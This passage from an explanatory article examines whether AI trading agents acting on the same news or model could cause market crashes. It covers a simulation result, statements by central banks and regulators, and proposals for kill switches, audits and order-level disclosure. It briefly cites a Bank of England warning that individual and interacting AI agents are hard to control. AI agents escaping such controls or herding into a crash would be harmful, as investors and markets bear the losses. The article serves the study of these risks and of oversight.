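| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Agents decide at different intervals, from 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% |

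Using three developers' models instead of one made no difference, because all three sold on this headline. Different instructions and slower selling helped, but their effect was limited. Even when 600 agents made decisions at different intervals, they caused a crash in 97% of runs. The outcome of the simulation therefore depends on how many shares go on sale within a few minutes, and human investors who followed the same rule would have the same effect.

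The simulated market is also thin. Selling about $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. The number of agents needed rises roughly in proportion to the market's depth, to about 1,500 in a market five times as deep. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of the AI-run trading accounts that the brokerage Robinhood reported in September 2026. But those 1,500 accounts would all have to hold the same stock, receive the same headline and sell everything at once.

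### What financial authorities have said

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in November 2024 that common AI models and data sources could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes two ways this could happen. If many banks used models with the same weakness, they could all misjudge the same risks and lend on the wrong terms. Trading firms using advanced AI could also build up similar positions and act alike in a crisis, which would amplify the shock.

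The mispricing of credit would resemble the failure of mortgage ratings before 2008, and the similar positions would resemble those that hedge funds held in August 2007. The Bank treated both as possibilities and noted that autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be widespread. It also cited an International Monetary Fund (IMF) report that more than half of the patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms now concerned AI.

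Bank officials have since repeated that the danger lies mostly in the future. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to Parliament in April 2026 that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks could grow rapidly (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

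In June, Breeden (2026) argued in *Agents of change* that AI agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers. She raised the possibility of "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The shared trigger could be a news story, as in both simulations, so the agents would not need to run on the same model.

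At the same conference, the IMF's Tobias Adrian asked in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026) whether the rapid rise in the value of AI companies was itself a source of systemic risk.

By November 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) had warned that common technologies and providers were making the financial system more interconnected. It also said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual AI agents and groups of interacting agents. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee still considered their use in systemically important functions to be limited.

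In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 80% of the firms that responded in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that 105 firms gave full responses and that the results describe those firms, not the whole sector.

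In a preliminary paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that monitoring cannot remove the risk of many agents depending on one underlying model, and that this dependence should be limited before adoption goes further. The two economists work in the Federal Reserve System but give only their own views. Their argument is mathematical, with illustrative numbers, and they describe fitting it to real markets as the central open problem. Such a limit would help if one model had a fault that others lacked, but would do little if a false headline led several developers' models to sell, as in Wang and Saxena's mixed market.

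The Bank of England is also gathering its own evidence by building a simulated market with the Deutsche Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in which language models act as portfolio managers. According to BIS's *Project Logos*, the aims include identifying what makes the agents behave alike and comparing them with traders that follow fixed rules. That comparison could show whether language models add to the herding that simpler programs already produce. The project was still under way when BIS last updated its description in June 2026.

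None of these statements describes a real market disruption that an authority traced to firms using the same AI model or data. The closest recent case involves hedge funds. The Bank's November report says that many of them borrow to follow similar strategies in government bonds, and that their efforts to reduce this borrowing contributed to a rise in French bond yields. It does not attribute the similarity to AI.

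The absence of a known case is only mildly reassuring, since few firms yet let agents act with broad autonomy. An authority might also miss one, because an order normally shows who placed it but not which model or news feed led to it. Ross and colleagues call for audits of how groups of models behave together, and mention that firms might be required to disclose where their models come from. If firms had to record the model and information behind each automated order, investigators could study a sudden fall in prices by comparing firms that used the same model but different news with firms that used different models but the same news, to see which had sold together.
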